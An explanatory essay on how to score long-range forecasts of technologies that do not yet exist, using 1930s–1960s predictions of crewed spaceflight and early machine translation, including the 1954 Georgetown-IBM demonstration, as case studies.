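# Forecasting technologies that have no working prototype yet

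## What counts as a prototype, and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials or processes people will invent, when they will invent them, and how well they will work. Its modern form dates from about 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next (National Research Council, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Many forecasts are about technologies that already exist in some form, such as computer chips, so forecasters can extend a measured trend. Forecasts about a technology that nobody has built, even in part, are harder to make and to check. Crewed spaceflight, machine translation, cures for cancer, fusion power and quantum computing were all once technologies of this kind. Transformative AI is AI that changes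 the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and people who argue about when it will arrive disagree, among other things, about whether any part of it has been built yet.

In 1935 nobody had sent anything into space. In March 1936 *Time* reported that the latest rocket of Robert Goddard, the American pioneer of liquid fuel, had climbed to around 7,500 feet, less than a mile and a half. The Moon is some 240,000 miles away. If an informed person in 1935 had forecast the date of the first Moon landing, we could now compare that forecast with the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. But to score it, we would first have to settle what the person was predicting, how sure they were, and how large an error to allow.

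### From a calculation to a product

A feasibility argument is a calculation from known science that a technology is possible, made before anyone has built it. In the 1930s the British Interplanetary Society, a club of enthusiasts, worked out a complete design for a Moon ship. According to Air & Space's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket*, they used only known physical principles and existing technologies. Their engine, a bank of 2,000 solid-fuel motors, would not have worked, but Apollo later used a three-man crew and a parachute descent to Earth, as they had proposed. They were right that people could make the trip, but the design gave them no way to predict when it would happen.

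A partial demonstration is the first device or result that does some of what the finished technology must do, at smaller scale or lower performance. A prototype does the whole task at least once, however badly or expensively. A product in use is something people routinely rely on, and it may arrive decades after the prototype or never. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which graded several hundred old predictions, gives flying cars as an example of this gap. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

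Engineers use finer scales, such as NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. Level 1 covers basic principles and level 2 a formulated concept, which is roughly where a feasibility argument sits. Level 3 is proof of concept and levels 4 and 5 are component testing, all of which would count as partial demonstrations. The word "prototype" first appears at level 6, and NASA uses it loosely. In the copy of the definitions posted by ENCQOR (2018), a Canadian research partnership, a single high-fidelity component running in a relevant environment qualifies. In the stricter sense, that is still a partial demonstration, because a component that works alone has not done the whole task.

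The stage also depends on the target, meaning the finished capability being forecast. NASA (2023) lists this among the known problems with its own scale, because assessors left the requirements unclear and a device might qualify for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars. Similarly, Apollo 11 was both the prototype and the arrival of the target if the target is landing people on the Moon and bringing them home, but it was only a prototype if the target is ordinary passenger travel to the Moon, which has still not arrived.

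Agreeing on the first partial demonstration is harder still. A timeline from Carleton University includes several candidates, each of which did some of what a Moon flight requires: Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, the German V-2 missile reaching space in 1944, the satellite Sputnik 1 in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin's flight in Vostok 1 in 1961. The choice affects how a forecast is classified. In January 1949, according to the newspaper item *Rocket to Moon Forecast*, R. C. Wood, a clergyman and fellow of the Royal Astronomical Society, gave the Americans "10 years or less" to send a rocket to the Moon and get it back. His forecast came after the first partial demonstration if that was the V-2, but before it if it was Sputnik. His score also depends on whether reaching the Moon is enough or the rocket had to return. A Soviet probe struck the Moon in September 1959, close to his date,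 but no craft went round the Moon and came back to Earth intact until 1968.

Secrecy complicates the matter further. Goddard did not announce his 1926 flight until a decade later, according to Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor*, so a forecaster in 1930 was working after the demonstration but could not have known about it. Surely a forecast should be classified by what the forecaster could have known. It is sensible to choose the milestone before looking at who was right, and then to check whether the result holds with a different one. For spaceflight, Sputnik is the better milestone, because reaching orbit takes about 70% of the speed needed to escape the Earth, and the V-2 managed about 15%. But this is a judgement, and preferring the V-2 is not a mistake.

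### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. If all ten happen, the forecaster was probably underconfident, and if only three happen, the forecaster was probably overconfident.

Ten events are a small sample, though. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each a 70% chance will see exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and five to nine happen 92% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% when the events really have an even chance will still see seven or more happen about one time in six.

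Calibration is also easy to get cheaply. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads to each toss of a fair coin. What the coin-tosser lacks is resolution, the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Suppose seven of ten events happen. Anna gave 70% to every one of them. Ben was certain of five, all of which happened, and gave 40% to the other five, of which two happened. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben has told his listeners far more. A common way to put calibration and resolution into one number is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

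Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Anna scores 0.21 and Ben 0.12, and the whole of the difference is resolution.

None of this works for a single technology. Suppose someone in 1935 gave a Moon landing by 1970 a 5% chance. The landing happened, but so do one in twenty of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5%, so this forecaster may still have been calibrated. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Asking about more dates for the same technology, such as a landing by 1950, 1960 or 1970, adds little because the date of the landing settles all the answers. Testing whether forecasters are calibrated about unbuilt technologies requires pooling many technologies, and the five famous cases are fewer than the ten in the example.

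A worse problem is that forecasters mostly left out probabilities. When Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts to grade, he found that they often came with no degree of confidence, or with words like "possibly" and "likely", which different people take to mean very different things. A partial solution is to treat a date given without a probability as a median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. If the forecasters are well calibrated, about half the events across many forecasts should then happen by their dates. This test is weak, and it relies on a guess about what the forecaster meant. A forecaster who names a year may have meant the most likely year, or a year by which the event would almost certainly have happened.

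### Temporal error and the 30% rule

A usable old forecast has a date. The temporal error is the year an event happened minus the year forecast for it, so it is negative if the event came early and positive if it came late. A ten-year error matters more for a forecast made five years ahead than for one made a century ahead, so Mullins sets the tolerance in proportion to the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it names. A forecast is right if the event falls within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it is right if the event comes between 1997 and 2003.

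The rule answers the question about 1935. Here is how four people who named a year for the first Moon landing would have fared:

| Year named in 1935 | Horizon | Window | Temporal error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 20 years | 1949–1961 | +14 | wrong |
| 1965 | 30 years | 1956–1974 | +4 | right |
| 1975 | 40 years | 1963–1987 | −6 | right |
| 1985 | 50 years | 1970–2000 | −16 | wrong |

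Any forecast year from 1962 to 1983 passes. A forecaster can be up to seven years too early or fourteen years too late, because a later forecast date has a longer horizon, and the allowed error grows with the horizon. This slightly favours cautious forecasters, which matters when comparing them with optimists.

Mullins calls the 30% tolerance subjective and reruns the analysis with tolerances from zero to 100%. The success rate also needs a baseline, since a wide enough window will catch some events by luck. Mullins assumes that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast in the trimmed data (36 years) and the largest error (23 years). The window for a ten-year forecast covers seven calendar years, so a blind guess has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of success. For a thirty-year forecast, the window covers nineteen years and the chance is 32%. The average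 over all horizons from one to 36 years is 21%, and it would be 33% with a tolerance of 50%. Muehlhauser, for whom Mullins did the study, does not find this baseline convincing. One weakness is that the 59 years are derived from the same data that the baseline is used to assess.

A forecast's score can depend as much on its wording as on the forecaster's foresight. In April 1930 *Science News*, in *From the April 19, 1930, issue*, carried a prediction by John Q. Stewart, a Princeton astronomer, that people would probably be able to travel to the Moon by the year 2050. Mullins reads "by the year" as naming that year, which gives a horizon of 120 years and a window from 2014 to 2086. Apollo 11 landed in 1969, so Stewart is wrong, with a temporal error of −81 years. Two years later the *Rotorua Morning Post* (1932), in *Journey to Moon*, reported from Stewart's new book that the trip would come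 within the next 100 years. Mullins reads "within" as a range, and counts the forecast as right if the event falls anywhere inside it. Apollo 11 falls between 1932 and 2032, so Stewart is right, and his error, measured from the middle of the range, shrinks to −13 years. His insight is unlikely to have improved that much in two years. The 1930 forecast was also correct if "by 2050" is read as a deadline, though as an estimate of the date it was 81 years too late.

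When a forecast technology has not yet arrived, we know only the minimum temporal error. If someone in 1970 forecast a technology for 2000 and it is still missing in 2026, the error is at least 26 years. Statisticians call such a value censored. The forecast can still be scored under the 30% rule, and it is wrong because its window closed in 2009. If a technology forecast in 2010 for 2025 is also still missing, that forecast cannot be scored yet because its window stays open into 2029.

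Mullins counts an event that never happened as a failure, but can compute temporal error only for events that did happen, and averaging those errors alone makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Suppose three people each forecast a different technology for 2000. One arrives in 1998, another arrives in 2004, and the third still hasn't arrived in 2026. The average error for the two arrivals is +1 year. Including the third technology raises the average to at least +9 years. The median is +4 years however late the third arrives, so it is the safer summary as long as fewer than half the technologies are missing.

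### Which forecasts to admit

A comparison across technologies needs rules for what to include, or the choice of examples will determine its result. One rule is that a forecast should have a date. In 1928, Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French aviation engineer who knew as much about rockets as almost anyone alive, insisted that people would eventually fly to the Moon. The press report *Flight to the Moon* gives his figure for the length of the trip, 49 hours, but no year, so his forecast can't be scored.

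The forecast should also concern a stated target. *Rockets to the Moon*, Carter's history of how science fiction and rocketry influenced each other, quotes the British enthusiast P. E. Cleator's 1936 claim that a trip to the Moon "is actually possible to-day". Unless the claim specifies the budget and whether the crew is expected to return, it is a feasibility argument, and grading it as a prediction would be unfair to Cleator whether it was marked right or wrong.

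Someone must also be able to trace the forecast to its original. The two newspaper versions of Stewart's forecast, for example, lead to opposite verdicts. One is a journalist's summary of a lecture in Brooklyn, and the other is a New Zealand paper's summary of a book. Perhaps Stewart changed his mind, or somebody rounded the number. According to the 1932 report, he also ruled out a lunar flight in "the next few decades". That prediction held for 37 years, but it does not appear in the 1930 report.

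Last, the forecaster should have relevant knowledge. This is the hardest condition to apply, and Wood, the clergyman with the astronomical fellowship, is a borderline case. The National Research Council advises choosing experts for demonstrated knowledge in the area and then checking them for bias. It is hard to satisfy both criteria, because the people who know most about an unbuilt technology are often asking for money to build it.

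Famous quotations make poor evidence, even when they are genuine, because people select them for how things turned out. After Goddard published his rocket proposal in 1919, the *New York Times* wrote that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against. People repeat the editorial because rockets later flew to the Moon. Carter's history contains many quotations that could mock experts or praise visionaries. A writer who wanted to mock experts could accurately quote the astronomer William Pickering, who joked in 1927 that the only feasible way to get to the Moon was through the eyepiece of a telescope, while one who wanted to praise visionaries could just as accurately quote Cleator from 1936. Muehlhauser finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on examples selected in this way.

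Such anthologies leave out the forecasts that were only moderately wrong. If a hundred people in 1935 had each predicted the year a technology would arrive, and sixty had missed by ten or fifteen years, none of those sixty predictions would have been quotable. The anthologies therefore exaggerate both the blunders and the triumphs, and they can't yield a success rate because no one knows how many forecasts people made in all. Better evidence comes from surveys and planning documents that recorded every answer before anyone knew the outcome.

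## Crewed spaceflight before and after Sputnik

Spaceflight forecasts are convenient to score because their two main targets have exact dates. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The two candidates for the first partial demonstration, the V-2 (first flown successfully in October 1942) and Sputnik 1 (October 1957), divide the forecasts into three periods. The evidence is patchy. The research institute RAND did not ask a panel of experts about space until 1964, so the earlier forecasts come mostly from books, magazines and newspapers.

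### What the rocket equation could settle

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the formula in 1903:

Δv = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, *v*ₑ is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, *m*₁ is its mass with empty tanks, and *m*₀/*m*₁ is the mass ratio. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, of which some 7.8 km/s is the orbital speed and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, which good liquid fuels can produce, the mass ratio must be e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Propellant then accounts for nearly 96% of the rocket's mass at launch, and the engines, tanks and crew must fit into the other 4%. The V-2 weighed 13 tonnes at launch, according to *Pioneers of Rocket Technology* (1965), and about 4 tonnes with its tanks empty, so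 its mass ratio was only a little over 3.

Staging solves this problem by having the rocket drop each set of tanks and engines once the tanks are empty. Suppose that tanks and engines make up a tenth of the mass of every fuelled stage. A 100-tonne rocket with a single stage would need 95.6 tonnes of propellant and 10.6 tonnes of tanks and engines, which add up to more than 100 tonnes. With two stages, each supplying half the speed, a rocket of the same mass can put about 1.5 tonnes into orbit. A third stage raises this to 2.2 tonnes. Faster exhaust also helps. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s and cuts the required mass ratio from 23 to 8.5.

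Few people outside Russia read Tsiolkovsky in his lifetime. Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking physicist from Transylvania, derived the equation independently and opened his 1923 book on rockets with four claims. The first three were about feasibility. Oberth argued that existing technology could build machines that climbed above the atmosphere, that better versions need not fall back to Earth, and that they could carry people. In the fourth, the only one about timing, he argued that building them might become worthwhile under certain economic conditions, which could arise within a few decades. *Chasing the Moon* recounts that a speaker in Russia gave a crowd much the same estimate a year later, saying that trips to the planets were at least a few decades away.

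J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, used the same equation to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1941 he calculated that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at take-off to bring a pound or two back from the Moon. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and a leading member of the British Interplanetary Society, checked this calculation in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He found nothing wrong with the mathematics, but Campbell had picked a wasteful route and assumed such gentle acceleration that the rocket burned most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Clarke put the right figure at very roughly a ton per pound. With exhaust at 3 km/s, a ton per pound corresponds to a total speed change of about 23 km/s, and Campbell's figure to a little over 60 km/s. Campbell overstated the speed change by a factor of less than three, but because the required mass grows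 exponentially with the speed change, his rocket was roughly a million times too heavy.

Spaceflight enthusiasts in the 1930s got the weight of a Moon ship about right but greatly underestimated the cost. In 1938 A. D. Ross, a professor in Western Australia, described a British plan for a three-stage ship. *Rocket Ship Plans* gives its weight as 5,000 tons, including a 20-ton passenger cabin. The Saturn V that launched Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes. Ross's ship was to cost £20 million (about $100 million at the time), and in the late 1930s *Time* reported that the British Interplanetary Society thought a voyage could start right away for about $1.25 million. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. Even allowing for inflation, the society's estimate was too low by a factor of thousands. Anyone could estimate the mass with the rocket equation, but the cost depended on years of testing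 and failure that nobody had yet been through.

The English astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed P. E. Cleator's book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936 and dismissed the idea of sending rockets into space as "essentially impracticable".

### Between the V-2 and Sputnik

The V-2 had a range of about 350 km and led governments to fund rockets. In 1945 its chief designer, Wernher von Braun, told American intelligence officers that multistage rockets could orbit the Earth, and by October a US Navy committee was recommending a satellite programme, according to *U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49*. The Army Air Forces did not want to leave satellites to the Navy, so General Curtis LeMay gave RAND, then a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, three weeks to write its own study.

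RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) is mostly a feasibility argument, though one contributor, Francis Clauser, added some thoughts on sending people. RAND's engineers designed two rockets, one with four stages burning alcohol and one with two stages burning hydrogen, a trade-off the rocket equation predicts. Nine months later Jimmy Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, wrote a follow-up paper about politics. He asked readers to imagine "the consternation and admiration that would be felt here" if another nation put up a satellite first. Lipp described the American reaction to Sputnik a decade early, but he gave no date, so the passage is not scored as a forecast.

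Plans for the Moon also became more realistic. Time's *Interplanetary Travel*, from 1946, described a 100-ton spaceship that needed nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen. With exhaust at 3 km/s, that mass ratio of 81 gives 13 km/s, about escape velocity plus losses. The amount of fuel looked so impractical that many people put their hopes in atomic energy. Some years later, *Time* reported that engineers wanted $4 billion and an effort like the one that built the atomic bomb, while the British astronomer J. G. Porter doubted that they could reach the Moon without atomic power. Apollo used chemical fuel and cost about six times what the engineers had asked for. That is a large error, but far smaller than the error in the $1.25 million estimate of the 1930s, probably because engineers had by then seen what it cost to develop a large rocket.

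Clarke's early forecasts were bolder about whether spaceflight would happen than about when. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2015) reproduces a 1950 preface in which he wrote that most of the fundamental techniques "already exist in embryo". Robinson (1999), in *Space-age Odysseus*, recalls that Clarke maintained through the 1940s and much of the 1950s that a Moon landing would come within decades. That was right but too vague to score. Clarke's novel *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, has the first ship leaving for the Moon in 1978. If that counts as a forecast, and a novelist's date may not, the error is −9 years. He was less cautious about satellites. Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) quotes the critic Clifton Fadiman, who heard him explain in 1952 that three space stations would make worldwide television possible within a decade. Uncrewed satellites completed a global network in 1969.

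The best-known forecast of the period came from von Braun and several colleagues, who described a crewed space station in the American magazine *Collier's* in 1952 and later in a book. Reuters' *Interplanetary Travel*, a dispatch printed in June 1953, describes the planned station as a wheel 250 feet wide with a crew of 80. It reports the team's view that people could build the station within ten years, so babies then being born might be only ten when men first left the Earth. Babies born that month were seven when Gagarin flew in space.

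Harold Spencer Jones, the Astronomer Royal (Britain's senior astronomer), endorsed the book. He accepted that interplanetary travel was a practical possibility "from the scientific and engineering points of view", but with so many problems to solve, he thought that half a century "would not be an unduly long time". The two forecasts are unusually useful because two experts considered the same plan at the same time and agreed that it would work, but gave dates forty years apart. For a person in orbit, von Braun's team's date was two years too late and Spencer Jones's was 42 years too late. Spencer Jones's forecast looks much better for the station they were actually discussing. The first crewed station, the Soviet Salyut 1, flew in 1971 with a crew of three, and nobody has built one for 80 people. Von Braun's team also thought that a station had to come before any trip to the Moon, but Apollo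 reached the Moon without one.

### "Utter bilge"

Woolley succeeded Spencer Jones as Astronomer Royal at the start of 1956, and his remark on arriving in London is among the most famous bad predictions in science. Most versions of it are wrong in some way. The earliest is in *The Spectator* of 6 January 1956, where the columnist Pharos (1956) reported that Woolley had announced at London Airport that all this talk of interplanetary travel was "utter bilge" and "rather rot". Ten days later *Time* printed a longer version, which Watson repeats in *Reaching for the Stars*. In that version, Woolley doubts that "anybody will ever put up enough money" and asks what good it would do. Two people who had heard him on the radio wrote to *New Scientist* in 1995 that his words were "All this talk about space travel is utter bilge, really", and that he then said putting a man on the Moon would cost as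 much as a major war.

Dworetsky, an astronomer at University College London, argued in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Woolley was answering a journalist's questions about flying saucers and Moon trips, and knew perfectly well about the plans to launch small satellites. On this reading, Woolley was complaining about the press. He had some cause, since even *Time* had reported in a 1952 cover story that practical rocket men worried their slow progress would disappoint an "oversold public". He was also right about the price, since the United States spent some $30 billion on the Korean War, not much more than it later spent on Apollo. Dworetsky thinks Woolley's only failure was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much on prestige. This is a little generous, given what Woolley had written in *Nature* twenty years before, but it is a fair account of the 1956 remark.

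People often credit Spencer Jones with saying "space travel is bunk" two weeks before Sputnik. Dworetsky regards this as a garbled version of Woolley's remark, although *New Scientist* attributed the phrase to Spencer Jones in 1959, when he was still alive and could have objected. He certainly made a worse forecast in *New Scientist* on 10 October 1957, six days after Sputnik's launch, when he gave his opinion that "generations will pass before man ever lands on the moon" and that anyone who got there would have little hope of coming back. The first crewed landing came less than twelve years later. He had become more pessimistic since 1953, although the evidence had become more favourable.

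Not all astronomers agreed, although both sides had been watching the same rockets. Fred Hoyle wrote in 1950 that interplanetary flight was "already a half-serious scientific project", according to *Exploring the Solar System*. In May 1957, The Spectator's *Going Up*, a review by a veteran of the British Interplanetary Society, called spaceflight "practically a fait accompli" and put the Astronomer Royal in the "crackpot fringe".

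### After Sputnik

*Look* magazine's forecast of American space travel, published after Sputnik in December 1957, was far less accurate than the one von Braun's team had made in 1953. Gizmodo reprints the magazine's timetable in *Space Travel Predictions from Look Magazine, 1957*. According to "best-informed opinion", the first piloted satellite would fly between 1970 and 1980, followed by a trip around the Moon in the 1980s and a landing in the 1990s. John Glenn orbited the Earth just over four years after the timetable appeared. The United States had not yet launched a satellite of its own when *Look* published it, which may explain the caution.

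The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* describes a 1963 BBC interview in which Clarke gave his own dates. He expected people to fly around the Moon "possibly in five years, certainly in ten" and to land around 1970. Apollo 8 flew around the Moon in December 1968. He thought that the Soviet Union might well land first and that the Americans were very unlikely to meet President Kennedy's goal of a landing before 1970, but they met it with five months to spare. He admitted that Mars was more speculative, but expected people to orbit it in 20 years and land in 25, by 1988.

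Here are the forecasts that can be dated, with the error measured from the middle of the range where the forecaster gave one:

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast | Temporal error | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart, 1930 | Travel to the Moon | 2050 | −81 | wrong |
| Von Braun's team, 1953 | First people in space | 1963 | −2 | right |
| Spencer Jones, 1953 | First people in space | 2003 | −42 | wrong |
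| *Look*, 1957 | Person in orbit | 1970–1980 | −14 | wrong |
| *Look*, 1957 | Moon landing | 1990s | −26 | wrong |
| Clarke, 1963 | Flight around the Moon | 1968–1973 | −2.5 | right |
| Clarke, 1963 | Moon landing | 1970 | −1 | right |
| Clarke, 1963 | Mars orbit | 1983 | at least +43 | wrong |
| Clarke, 1963 | Mars landing | 1988 | at least +38 | wrong |

Every event in the table that has happened came earlier than forecast. Interviewing Clarke, Patrick Moore remarked that space research had gone much faster than Clarke and the other pioneers had believed possible, but that it was too early to say whether the pace would last.

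The high level of funding for spaceflight did not last, and that explains most of the difference between Clarke's Moon forecasts and his Mars forecasts. By 1963 the Moon landing had a deadline, an organisation and, by Clarke's own figure, $10 million a day, so he only had to judge how far the timetable of a funded programme would slip. Mars had no programme, so he extrapolated from the previous few years. He allowed eighteen years between the Moon and Mars, when only three and a half had separated Sputnik from Gagarin, and The Space Review calls the extrapolation almost conservative for its time. But NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966, three years before the landing, and had fallen to about 1% by the mid-1970s, as the Vietnam War and the Great Society's social programmes competed for money.

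Mars is also harder than the Moon in ways that a trend in launches does not capture. Apollo 11 took eight days. A Mars expedition takes two to three years, because the crew must wait for the planets to line up again before coming home. Three astronauts who each use 5 kg of food, water and oxygen a day need 120 kg for eight days and 13.5 tonnes for 900 days. The Saturn V weighed more than 60 tonnes on the launch pad for each tonne it sent towards the Moon. At that ratio, the supplies alone would add over 800 tonnes to the launch weight, unless the crew recycled them. Radiation, which did not come up in the interview, is a further problem.

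Clarke also underestimated machines, arguing that automatic probes soon break down for want of "a man with a screwdriver". Robots proved far cheaper than crews and good enough for most of the science, which removed one of the main reasons for sending people. Clarke had been less optimistic about spaceflight in 1950. According to Robinson, he told the British Interplanetary Society that year that only scientific bases would ever be practical on the Moon and planets, and that spaceflight "might prove an anticlimax".

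The Moon forecasts are the ones people remember. *The prophet business* (Skogerboe and Baneke, 2025) traces how Clarke, broadcasters, companies and governments built his reputation as the prophet of the space age. His 1945 paper on communications satellites attracted little attention when it appeared, and became the main evidence for that reputation only after Sputnik. This history doesn't make his Moon dates less accurate, but it does make him a poor sample of what informed people expected.

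### Political funding and technical insight

Technical insight clearly helped forecasters judge whether crewed spaceflight was possible at all. Campbell, and Woolley in 1936, lacked it and were wrong on that question. But among people who accepted that spaceflight was possible, insight does not explain why some predicted the date better than others, and the successful forecasters may have been lucky in what politicians decided. Spencer Jones and von Braun agreed about the engineering in 1953, and Woolley in 1956 had a better idea of the cost than von Braun's side did.

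Von Braun's date was also partly luck. His ten-year timetable was for a space station programme and depended on funding that never came. Gagarin instead rode a modified R-7, a missile that the Soviet Union had built to carry nuclear warheads, and Glenn rode an Atlas, its American counterpart. A date can also be right when the argument for it is worthless. In December 1953, *Out of This World* compared astronautics with powered flight, which had arrived 37 years after the founding of the Aeronautical Society. Adding 37 years to 1933, when the British Interplanetary Society was founded, gives 1970, which is as good a date for the Moon landing as Clarke's.

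Still, a well-informed person in 1953 could have predicted orbital flight without predicting the space race. Both superpowers wanted missiles that could cross the world, and a rocket that can do that is almost powerful enough to reach orbit. But the Moon landing required the Saturn V, a rocket no army needed. Kennedy asked Congress for the landing in May 1961, six weeks after Gagarin's flight, because he wanted a contest that the United States could win. Without that decision, *Look*'s dates might seem less foolish today. I think a forecaster could have worked out that a Moon landing was possible, but its date depended largely on funding.

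Funding alone was not enough to reach the Moon. The Soviet Union also built a Moon rocket, the N1, and all four of its test launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. A large budget in 1935 could not have bought a quick landing with the British Interplanetary Society's 2,000 solid-fuel motors. Spending worked in the 1960s because the remaining problems were mostly size and reliability, which engineers could work on with tests and factories.

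Sputnik complicates any comparison of forecasts made before and after it. It gave forecasters something to measure, as a partial demonstration should, but it also frightened the United States into spending more, which brought forward the events they were trying to date. *Look*'s experts had the new information about rockets but do not seem to have allowed for the satellite's effect on Congress, though Lipp had described such an effect in 1947.

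## Machine translation before and after the 1954 demonstration

The arrival of machine translation is harder to date than the Moon landing because computers have produced rough translations since the 1950s and good ones only recently. The date depends on how good a translation has to be. The target here is automatic translation of ordinary text that readers can use without a human editor. Read loosely, this means readers can get the information they need from the translation, even if it is clumsy; read strictly, it means they can rely on it as they would on the work of a qualified human translator. The first partial demonstration was the Georgetown-IBM experiment of January 1954, in which a computer translated about sixty Russian sentences into English.

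### Translation as code-breaking

An idea from Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, set off research in machine translation. Another mathematician had told him about a colleague who deciphered a coded message in Turkish without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. From this Weaver concluded that languages must share statistical patterns that a machine could use. In 1947 he suggested to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, that a Russian article was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener thought the mechanisation of language "very premature".

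Weaver set out the idea anyway in *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to some 200 acquaintances. The main obstacle was ambiguity. "Fast", for example, can mean either rapid or motionless. A reader who sees only that word cannot tell which meaning applies, but can if they also see enough words on either side. Weaver wanted researchers to find the smallest number of words that would be enough. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable but translation with a known percentage of errors was almost surely attainable, though he did not say when. This was a weaker feasibility argument than the rocket equation, which engineers could use to calculate how much fuel a Moon rocket needed. Nobody could calculate from Weaver's memorandum how much text or computer memory translation needed.

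In 1951 MIT gave Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher of language, the first research post in machine translation. His survey that year, *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), was much gloomier than Weaver's memorandum. If each word in a 25-word German sentence has two possible English renderings, the sentence has 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible English versions. Bar-Hillel thought a machine could choose correctly only if it had the frequency of each pair or triple of words, which no linguist knew, or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to build. He concluded that accurate, fully automatic translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future" and recommended that machines work with human editors. In June 1952 he opened the first conference on the subject with *Mechanical Translation* (1952), which called fully automatic translation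 "practically excluded", even for scientific texts.

Neither man named a year, so there is no temporal error to calculate for the period before the demonstration. There were also very few researchers to ask for a forecast. Bar-Hillel later estimated that in mid-1952 machine translation research worldwide amounted to about three full-time workers and $10,000 a year.

### Sixty sentences in New York

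Léon Dostert, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University. He went to the 1952 conference as a sceptic and came back convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. He persuaded IBM, whose founder he knew, to collaborate. IBM's 701 computer had less than 50 kilobytes of memory available for the job, most of it on slow magnetic drums.

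Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the system worked. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, wrote a dictionary of about 250 Russian stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers. The stem *ugl-*, for instance, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next entry for the number 221 or 222. The ending *-a* had the code 222, so the program printed the second equivalent, "angle". Other codes dealt with word order. According to the Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954), the program found a matching pair of codes in *gyeneral mayor* and printed the words in reverse order, as "major general". Five of the six rules chose, dropped or rearranged words by checking the codes on neighbouring words, and the sixth copied the English equivalent.

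The translations from the 1954 demonstration were impressively readable. Newspapers quoted "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" and a sentence about the length of an arc, but most of the examples were about chemistry, such as how to get starch from potatoes.

But the same people had chosen the sentences and written the rules, so success showed mainly that they had done both carefully. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins's fuller account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, shows how much of the work the linguists had done in advance. One Russian verb had to be translated as "are constructed" for roads and houses but as "line up" for troops. The program chose correctly because Garvin had given the words for roads and houses one code and the word for troops another. To cover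 Russian in general, somebody would have had to make the same decision for every noun that might come before the verb, and then do the same for other verbs.

A larger dictionary would not have been enough either. In his 1951 survey, Bar-Hillel estimated that a well-chosen list of 10,000 words would cover a little over 90% of the words in an average text. At 90% coverage, if missing words fell at random, a twenty-word sentence would have only about a 12% chance of containing none. The missing words would also tend to be the rare ones, which carry the most information.

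Dostert admitted that nobody could yet feed a whole Russian book into a machine and get it back in English. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might well have been achieved. He thought scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's side of the project, said the company would design a special translating machine. According to a newspaper report reprinted by Hutchins (1994), the machine would be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars expected to have finished the linguistic work.

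These forecasts were almost a programme timetable, but Dostert had no funds for the programme, and the demonstration was partly meant to attract them. People have also attributed bolder claims to the experiment than its organisers are known to have made. The *New York Herald Tribune* predicted that a machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", picking the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins found no other report of this prediction and thinks the journalist probably made it up.

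The demonstration attracted funding indirectly, by prompting Soviet researchers who read about it to build a similar system, which was running by early 1956. That June, Georgetown received its first large grant, officially from the National Science Foundation but really from the CIA. The new Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them. By the end of 1958, Bar-Hillel estimated, between 200 and 250 people worldwide were working full-time on machine translation, at a cost of $3 million a year. Like Sputnik, the demonstration changed the funding that forecasters had to predict. With the extra money, rocket engineers soon put people in orbit, while translation researchers mostly learned how hard their problem was.

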